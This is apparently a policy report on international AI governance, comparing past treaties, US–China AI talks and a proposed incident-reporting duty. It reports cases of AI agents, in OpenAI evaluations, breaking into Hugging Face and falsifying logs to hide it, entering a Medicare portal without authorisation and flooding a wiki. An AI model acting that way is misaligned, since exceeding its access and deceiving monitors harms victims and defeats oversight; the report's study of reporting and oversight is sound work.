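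Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, told Politico that meetings in December or January and then in March usually determine what leaders will try to agree in November. If that holds for the next British summit, in Manchester, its text will largely take shape by the spring of 2027.

### The four agreements compared

The durations below run from different starting points, because "serious talks" began in a different way each time.

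| Agreement | Trigger | Time to signature or adoption | What negotiators left out | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Fear of fallout; better relations after the Cuban missile crisis | 34 days from Khrushchev's offer, after eight years of talks | Underground tests; France and China | Each party's own instruments |
| Notification convention (1986) | Chernobyl | About four months from the IAEA board's decision | Weapons; accidents without effects abroad; a deadline in hours | Neighbours' radiation monitors; optional dispute procedures |
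| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Evidence of damage to the ozone layer | 30 months from the Vienna Convention | A complete phase-out; a penalty procedure; the fund | National data on production and trade |
| London G20 summit (2009) | Financial crisis | Between four and five months from the Washington summit | Legal duties; detailed banking rules | Progress reports by the G20 |

Of the four agreements, only the London agreement was not a treaty. The three treaties passed different parts of the five-part test. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol were clear enough for an outsider to identify a breach, while the notification convention was vague about when its duty began. None of the four started with a strong penalty for members. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures came closest, but they applied to countries that had not joined.

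### How closely AI resembles these cases

The number of actors is the smallest difference between AI and these earlier cases. The United States and China could cover much of the AI field between them, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons in 1963. Including more states would not necessarily prevent an agreement, since 62 states reached one in Vienna. A larger difference is that private companies own the AI models, whereas the nuclear powers owned their weapons.

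Measurement is a greater problem. Fallout and radiation drift across borders, where other governments can detect them without permission. CFCs are not so easily detected, but factories make them in bulk and customs officers can count them. A frontier model emits nothing that other governments could detect from abroad, and counting data centres would not show inspectors what the model can do. An AI system that breaks out of its limits inside a company's own network may leave no evidence outside the company. The 1963 negotiators limited their agreement to what they could detect, which is another reason to base an AI text on things that outsiders can count.

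None of the earlier agreements required governments to restrict the main product of a booming industry. Only the people who prepared atmospheric tests earned a living from them. CFCs were profitable, but the chemical companies that made them had many other products. Banks were very valuable in normal times, but by April 2009 many depended on public money and could not easily refuse new rules. The leading AI companies have no such weakness at present, and any rule that delays a new model also delays their income.

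Substitutes made the first and third agreements much easier to accept. The superpowers could continue their tests underground, and manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. There is no obvious substitute for a more capable model if a rival has one. But a narrower rule might still allow a substitute. A company barred from releasing an untested model can test it and release it a month later, which is expensive but doesn't require abandoning the product.

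Governments reached these agreements without full consensus on the evidence. During the fallout debate, the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed health. According to Burr and Montford, American data had also made underground tests seem harder to detect than experts believed in 1958, but those data turned out to be wrong. In 1987 governments acted to protect the ozone layer as a precaution, before scientists had proved that its thinning was harming people. So uncertainty about AI's risks does not by itself rule out an agreement. But the disagreement about AI is broader. Ozone experts argued about how much damage a known group of chemicals would do, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether some of the worst dangers are real.

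### Why the precedents may mislead

These four agreements are famous because they succeeded. Quick agreements are cases in which the conditions were already good, so studying them teaches little about how to create those conditions. The biological weapons protocol had a chairman's text, the support of most delegations and a deadline, and it still failed. A draft, a crisis and a determined host are not enough either, since otherwise there would be many more agreements like these.

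The test ban took eight years from its first meeting, although the Moscow talks took only ten days. The talks could be that short because Khrushchev had changed his mind on 2 July, for reasons that no conference organiser could have supplied, including his quarrel with China. Similarly, British officials could prepare an excellent text for Manchester and still fail because neither Washington nor Beijing had changed its position.

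A more serious objection is that the parties to these agreements gave up less than some AI proposals would require. In 1963 they gave up one method of testing nuclear weapons but kept the weapons. In 1986 they accepted a little embarrassment, and in 2009 they gave up some freedom over how they regulated banks, just after a banking crisis. The Montreal Protocol required more, but nothing that would decide a war. The most demanding AI proposals would require the leading powers to risk their lead, and these precedents cannot show that such a sacrifice is possible.

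A quick partial agreement could also make a full one less likely. Public anger about nuclear tests faded once the tests moved underground, and the more difficult treaty took another 33 years. An AI agreement that dealt only with the most visible problems, such as public incidents, could similarly reassure voters while companies continued riskier work in private. The Montreal Protocol avoided this because its members had to review its limits on a fixed schedule, and an AI agreement could easily copy that clause.

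Three of the four agreements also followed an event that ordinary people had felt or feared, and the ozone agreement had new measurements of a physical change. Nothing in AI has had quite the same effect on governments. An unnamed source told Politico that a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 convinced Burnham that the matter had become serious. A single attack on a British ministry will not have concerned the Chinese or American governments as much as it did Britain's.

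These objections are strong against any plan to limit how powerful AI models may become. They are weaker against an agreement to report accidents or to give an existing body a permanent job, because the agreements of 1986 and 2009 did those things without requiring anyone to fall behind a rival. The nuclear comparison is still only partial, because a government that hid a reactor accident could expect its neighbours' monitors to reveal it within days, while a company that hides an AI incident faces no similar monitoring.

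## What will the United States and China accept?

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders have also endorsed human control over the technology. So far the two countries have accepted nothing that would slow their companies down or let anyone else check what those companies do.

No other pair of states matters as much, since an agreement without them would not reach most of the developers of frontier models.

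### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards they published separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both sides have repeated these complaints since.

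President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, reached a more definite result in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy on its own in 2022, so the agreement required nothing new of it, and neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. But the promise is clear to both sides, because it covers a single decision that very few people can make.

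The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House mostly emphasised trade, and called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, which compares the two accounts. The governments also promised to support each other as hosts of the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies (the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). That gave the presidents two more occasions to meet after Xi's visit to Washington in the autumn.

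### Two accounts of the September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. The talks were the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry described them in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some reports called them the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but diplomats and national security officials had already held one in Geneva. The new negotiators are closer to their presidents, which probably helps. However, AI now shares an agenda with tariffs and farm exports, so either side could trade it away for something else.

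Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and the White House published the results late the next day. The table compares the White House's wording with the Chinese wording. The White House's wording is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording accompanies Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese business publication Caixin, except for the last entry, which comes from a spokesperson's statement in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

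| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Term for the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the wording that the United States uses |

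The two versions match on everything except the name. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to a term, while Beijing said only that it respected Washington's choice and kept using its own term. If the two governments can describe such a simple point differently, they could do the same with "serious incident".

Neither account explains when a government should use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Descriptions of the channel's scope have varied since:

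- Bessent first proposed notifying each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.
- The White House fact sheet refers to SI incidents of any kind.
- In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).
- The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News describes a channel for major emergencies.

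An AI agent that broke into a foreign company's servers for an hour would count under the White House wording and perhaps under none of the others. As of 17 November, nearly two months after the summit, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of this in private, but until they publish it, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether failing to send a warning breaks the agreement.

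### Shenzhen and the promise on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His descriptions of the agreement varied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

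The first version would cover even automatic air defence systems. The last would allow them, and would also let a general approve an offensive and leave the choice of every target to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

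The broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed in the room, as Bessent reported, since Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. But the agreement was oral and only the American side has described it, so China cannot be held to it.

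On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced something broader, telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had publicly explained how the military principle would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

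Applied to the whole bilateral record, the five-part test gives these results:

| Pledge | Where it appears | Parts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments' accounts | Who and what |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments' accounts | Who, what and by when; how measured, if either side announces the meeting |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments' accounts | Who; what, in part |
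| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Who; what, in part |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters | Who |

The pledges covered more in 2026 than in 2024, but their wording was looser. Both governments published the narrow promise made in Lima in 2024. The 2026 promise made in Shenzhen covered all major military action, and one official described it on television.

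Only the dialogue comes close to being a rule, and it requires only a meeting. Its deadline is also unclear. The Korea Times took the next "exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. United Daily News reported that the governments had set a separate session for 27 November, after originally agreeing only on the fourth quarter of the year. By 4 December neither government appeared to have published a result from that session. If it slipped to mid-December, it would miss the November date but still fall within the fourth quarter, so the United States and China could disagree about whether anyone was late.

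### American aims

The Trump administration objects most strongly to rules made by international bodies. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He thinks AI is almost entirely good, with a few bad elements that need watching, and he fears that regulation would destroy its potential. He also believes that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, and told reporters after the trip that "whoever wins SI wins".

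Bessent says that the best defence against AI-based cyberattacks, which he attributes to Chinese models, is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On this view, a rule that slowed the leading companies would leave everyone more exposed to attackers, who would not obey it. Bessent overstated his case when he said that "any" such attack comes from Chinese models, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

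American policy still leaves room for an agreement with China alone. Trump's phrase "the two of us" fits his objection to global regulation, because a bilateral agreement would not give an international body or a coalition of smaller states any say over American companies. He has set conditions even for a bilateral agreement, telling Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

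### Chinese aims

Chinese officials want AI to remain under human control and governments to cooperate on managing it. At the White House in September, Xi said that the United States and China had the capability and the responsibility to ensure this. China has long preferred to agree on rules at the United Nations, because every developing country has a seat there and American allies cannot settle the text among themselves.

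China has also created its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reports. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. The organisation could spread Chinese standards and models even if it never writes a safety rule. It also weakens China's claim to want a single process centred on the United Nations, although Beijing would probably answer that the two can work together.

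On 13 November, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, asked for the leaders' shared understandings to be turned into concrete policies and actions. He also opposed stretching the concept of security too far in relations between the two countries (Minh Phương, 2026, in *Trung Quốc*). He was probably thinking of American limits on technology exports, which Washington justifies on security grounds.

"Human control" is easy for China to support because nobody has defined it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. The American military has a similar interest. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments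 specify which decisions humans must make. Both governments could still claim to have kept their commitment to human control, because a person would give the final order.

Trump has given two incompatible descriptions of what China wants. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. After the summit, according to Al Bayan, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. Neither description fits Xi's public remarks very well, so Trump's summaries are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

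### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese developers' compute. Bessent said in November that the most powerful chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that buyers needed a licence. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

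Loosening these controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. The two governments therefore disagree about whether chip controls and AI safety belong in the same negotiation. Bessent treats competition and safety as separate subjects, which lets Washington restrict chips while discussing incidents. In Beijing's view, the United States is asking for restraint while trying to keep China's industry behind. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, made this objection at the UN Security Council in September, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

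Trade negotiators might seek a deal in which the United States relaxes some chip controls and China accepts obligations on its developers, but it would be hard to arrange. Washington would give up part of the lead it is trying to protect, and China may not value the offer as much as it once did. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 because China is building its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but he pointed out that China would then make its own.

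His cabinet has been divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China. Bessent has taken a harder line, though he plays down the difference. Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that an offer from one department would stand if another objected.

The controls also create a more practical problem for any rule based on compute. To show compliance, a Chinese developer would have to disclose how many advanced chips it used and where they were. American officials could use the same information to find chips that had reached China without a licence, or foreign data centres that had rented out such chips, so the developer would have a good reason to report nothing. An agreement could limit how governments use the information, but China would have to trust Washington to respect the limit.

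Export controls have not stopped the talks, however. The presidents met in Shenzhen despite the new measures, and neither side cancelled the AI dialogue over them. The controls are more likely to limit what the talks can cover, though a warning about an escaped model does not require either side to reveal its chip supply.

### The case that shared rules are premature

Opponents of shared rules make several separate arguments, and the replies to them are not equally good.

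Governments may not yet know enough to choose sensible rules. A limit based on a mistaken idea of the danger could block useful medicine or software and leave the real threat untouched. Liao gives this argument some support by saying that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, but he concludes that governments should develop them now, "before paying a terrible price". The UN's scientific panel has also warned that conclusive proof may come too late. These arguments against waiting best support rules that gather evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, because governments can adopt them without knowing which risks will turn out to matter. They give much less support to a permanent limit on what models may do.

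A rule may also help a rival that secretly breaks it. The two governments have opposite reasons to dislike the same rule. A freeze on new models could let China catch up with the United States or keep it in second place, depending on how well each side obeyed. The best reply to these concerns comes from Bessent, who said that requiring a human to be involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". Similarly, a country can send a warning about an incident and still build the better model. This reply does not apply to rules that would delay a release.

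Shared rules could also favour large companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council in September for common rules. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily satisfy the system they want, which includes extensive testing and verification. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a greater danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team's requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

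Governments can answer part of this objection by exempting small developers, as the compute thresholds in the European Union and California already do. Such thresholds do little for developers of open models, who cannot monitor or recall copies that anyone can download and run. Duties designed for closed services would therefore be hardest on them. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Beijing could reasonably see such duties as aimed at its companies.

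Altman also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. This weakens the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. But one company's voluntary pause gives a government no information about what its rival is doing in the meantime.

### How much further the two governments might go

Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also doubted there would be a slowdown, without ruling out any result. The summit turned out much as both expected.

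Little has happened since then to suggest the governments will soon go much further. In a speech before Shenzhen, Bessent promised an exchange of methods for testing models before release, and the summit added two oral announcements. The US administration still rejects global rules, and it tightened chip controls in the same week that it praised cooperation. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. If he is right, the two governments will go much further only after a disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

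Others see room for limited steps. Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would demand more than the incident channel, because companies would have to act before any harm occurred. Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding verification and a global alert system later. The ban should be the easiest step, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, but for the same reason it would change little until verification was added.

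The narrow view seems closer to the evidence. Washington and Beijing have agreed to things that left their relative positions alone, and have resisted or ignored proposals that might change them. They could still do much more within that limit. They could define a serious incident, name the officials to call, and publish both without slowing the development of any model.

Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are also due to be discussed there, so AI may get little time. The two governments could include the military promise, as Bessent describes it, in a statement they both publish, and it would take only one sentence. If Xi agreed to it in Shenzhen, as Bessent says, he should have no difficulty agreeing to it in writing.

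## What would a shared duty to report AI incidents require?

The United States and China agreed in September to warn each other about AI incidents. Before either government can send a warning, a company has to notice the event, and a domestic law has to require the company to report it. An authority then has to judge whether the event is serious enough to meet a threshold that both governments accept. Finally, a named contact in the other country has to receive the warning, under rules on who else may see it.

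In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, nearly does so, or acts outside its authorised limits. Most existing laws define the term more narrowly and were written for a country's own regulators rather than for other countries.

### How the Medicare report travelled

An Australian case from 2026 shows how a report can go wrong at almost every step. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

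A duty to report incidents would also require companies to keep records, because they may discover an incident long after it happens. OpenAI did not detect the Medicare breach for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company found it while looking into past incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and might never have found it otherwise. Australia's systems had missed it too. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission warns that the signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before a company becomes aware of it.

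No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills to change this have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The White House Accord doesn't require reports to regulators either. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report AI-related breaches, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce them. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to disclose the incident. After learning of it, the company waited 29 days, until 10 September, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

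Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. This was reasonable for an intrusion in which nobody seemed to have lost personal data. Eight days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" about it. The rating reflected what the intruder had taken, but not that an AI agent had entered a government system without its developer intending it to. Staff at Australia's AI Safety Institute were the officials most likely to recognise that distinction, but they heard of the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser had asked whether anyone had involved them.

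The case tested whether a warning would reach the right person, but not whether one government would warn another, because OpenAI wrote to Australia directly. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, which attracts hoaxes and was checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, found out on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. Albanese's office found out on 19 September. Albanese had good reason to complain that OpenAI took 84 days after the breach to send the email, but his own government took another nine days to tell his office.

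The two sides also had no agreed rules on secrecy. Both had sensible reasons for keeping quiet, but they were working out the rules during the incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with accounts of six incidents, but not this one. The framework puts cases that affect an outside organisation on a "Slow Track", which can give the victim time to repair its systems before attackers read about the case. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Meanwhile, a minister's staff were trying to work out whether the company was about to announce it.

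### What counts as an incident

OpenAI had promised its framework a few weeks earlier, after news that its agents had filled a German wiki. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks. Without a definition that covered the incident, it was hard to establish that they were late in reporting it.

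The table compares the main existing texts. The row on the Code is based on the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the other rows are based on the laws and frameworks themselves. For New York, the table uses Governor Kathy Hochul's office's description of when the reporting period starts.

| Text | What counts | Deadline | Clock starts when | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
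| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including cyberattacks | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm, breaches of fundamental rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, caused by a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Authority of the member state where it happened |
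| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, any suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | A state office |
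| OECD common reporting framework | Harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment | None | Not applicable | Nobody in particular; it is a shared format |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Harm to networks or data above a set severity, with or without AI | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Not specific to AI developers | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority |

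The definitions conflict more seriously than the deadlines do. California's rules mostly cover incidents in which someone has died or been hurt, so the Medicare breach would probably not count there. The Hugging Face attack might count as deception because, according to VOA, the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. But California's clause covers only deception aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring, and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute that the attack met either condition. The EU Code explicitly lists cyberattacks, so it fits the Hugging Face attack best, but a company could still argue that the Medicare breach was not "serious".

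Near misses mostly fall outside these rules. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and companies need to mention near misses only when they form a pattern connected with an actual incident. The OECD uses the separate term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Its framework, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), has 29 criteria for describing an incident. No company has to use the form, but anyone who does must fill in seven of the criteria. A common form would still help two governments that disagree about severity, because they could exchange the same facts and each draw its own conclusion.

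China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from the Cyberspace Administration's rules on cybersecurity incidents rather than a law on AI. Those rules, in force since November 2025, place the duty to report on whoever operates the damaged network in China, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a server abroad may not have to report it under them. China has recently gone further on prevention. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration now requires safety testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But the Administration shares oversight of AI with several ministries, and China has no single specialised body that would be the natural place to send a report about a frontier model.

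None of these texts would have required anyone to send the Medicare report to Canberra. A company that obeyed all of them would have told officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. California's law lets state officials pass reports to the federal government, but it does not oblige anyone to warn a foreign government.

### When the clock starts

The Hugging Face case had a very different timetable. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

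The next table shows when each rule would have required a report, counting from the event and from its discovery. It assumes that each rule covered both events, which is a generous reading of the American laws, and that New York's act was already in force. For Medicare, the table uses 12 August as the date of discovery, because OpenAI knew by then at the latest.

| Deadline | Medicare, from event (18 June) | Medicare, from discovery (12 August) | Hugging Face, from event (11 July) | Hugging Face, from discovery (20 July) |
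|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 21 June | 15 August | 14 July | 23 July |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 23 June | 17 August | 16 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 3 July | 27 August | 26 July | 4 August |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email of 10 September came after every date in the table. Even California's deadline, counted from discovery, had passed two weeks earlier.

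Whether deadlines run from the event or from its discovery matters much more in the Hugging Face case. If they had run from the event, the two shorter ones would have passed before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had time to meet all three deadlines if they ran from discovery. It publicly admitted its agents' role in July, within California's 15 days, although a public statement is not a report to an authority.

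All the laws in the table count the reporting deadline from some form of knowledge of the incident. This is fairer to a company deceived by its own system, but it also rewards companies for not looking for incidents. In the Medicare case, 55 of the 84 days passed before that count would have begun, and a developer that never reviewed its logs would never have had a deadline.

"Discovery" is also ambiguous. Under the EU Code, a company must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. If the deadline instead runs from when a company "determines" that an incident occurred, the company can wait longer to report. Under that rule, OpenAI could have argued that it was still determining the facts for most of the four weeks before it wrote to Australia.

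The EU Code allows incomplete early reports, which addresses the usual excuse for waiting, that early reports contain mistakes. A company states which facts it does not yet have, sends an update at least every four weeks, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Root-cause analysis can wait for the later reports. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, expressed a similar view at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

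A reporting deadline that starts when an incident is suspected, with a separate duty to check the logs at fixed intervals, would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that this is feasible. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the company introduced real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity, and then alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. The company was under intense public scrutiny that week, so its speed may not be typical.

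### What the US–China channel still lacks

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. The channel has no agreed definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash.

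Specialists who spoke to VOA expect different kinds of incidents to require a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If a Chinese agent did to an American agency what OpenAI's did to Medicare, Beijing would have to send a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

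Triolo's threshold seems better for a first agreement, because officials can usually establish whether an agent had permission more quickly than they can add up the damage. But it would produce many more alerts, most of them about minor events. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The channel would then need separate routes for routine alerts and emergencies.

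Sisson also distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government is unlikely to announce an attack it ordered, and a developer may not know that criminals are using its model. An unexplained accident can still be dangerous, because the affected country may mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An alert could not prove this, since an attacker could also claim that its agent had escaped. But an early alert that helped the victim stop the intrusion would be more believable than an explanation given after the victim had traced it.

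The channel needs staff who can recognise a serious message. Triolo suggests technical staff in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American institute is an obvious candidate, but China would first have to choose among its agencies. Both countries could set up permanent contact points like those in the nuclear accident convention.

There are also no rules to protect the information, and Triolo thinks the channel needs them to last through tense periods. Neither side has much reason to trust the other with details. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that American officials would search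 its incident report for evidence in that dispute.

Triolo, like Lee and Hedlin, thinks that both countries must first make their own companies report. They are right that the channel would otherwise miss whatever companies keep to themselves. But the governments could begin with events they learn about in other ways, such as from victims or the press, while their legislatures catch up. A group of states that wanted the complete system could write it in a paragraph:

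> Each participating government will require developers of frontier models to report to a named national authority any case where one of their AI systems enters a computer system without permission. Developers will report within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect one, and will check their AI systems' activity logs at least every 30 days. If the computer system is in another participating country, the authority will alert that country's contact point within 24 hours. The alert will include what happened and when, which system the AI entered, and whether the activity has stopped. The receiving government will share the alert only with those who need it to respond, and will not use it to enforce trade or export controls.

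Under this text, OpenAI would have had to check the relevant logs by 18 July and report by 21 July, and the alert would have reached Australia by 22 July, 50 days before the email did. The draft passes the first four parts of the five-part test. It has no penalty for a government that fails to send an alert, and it depends on each country to punish its own developers. It is also deliberately narrow. It would not cover a model that helps someone make a weapon, and it might not cover agents that fill a public wiki, because they may not be entering anything without permission.

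### Weaknesses, blame and silence

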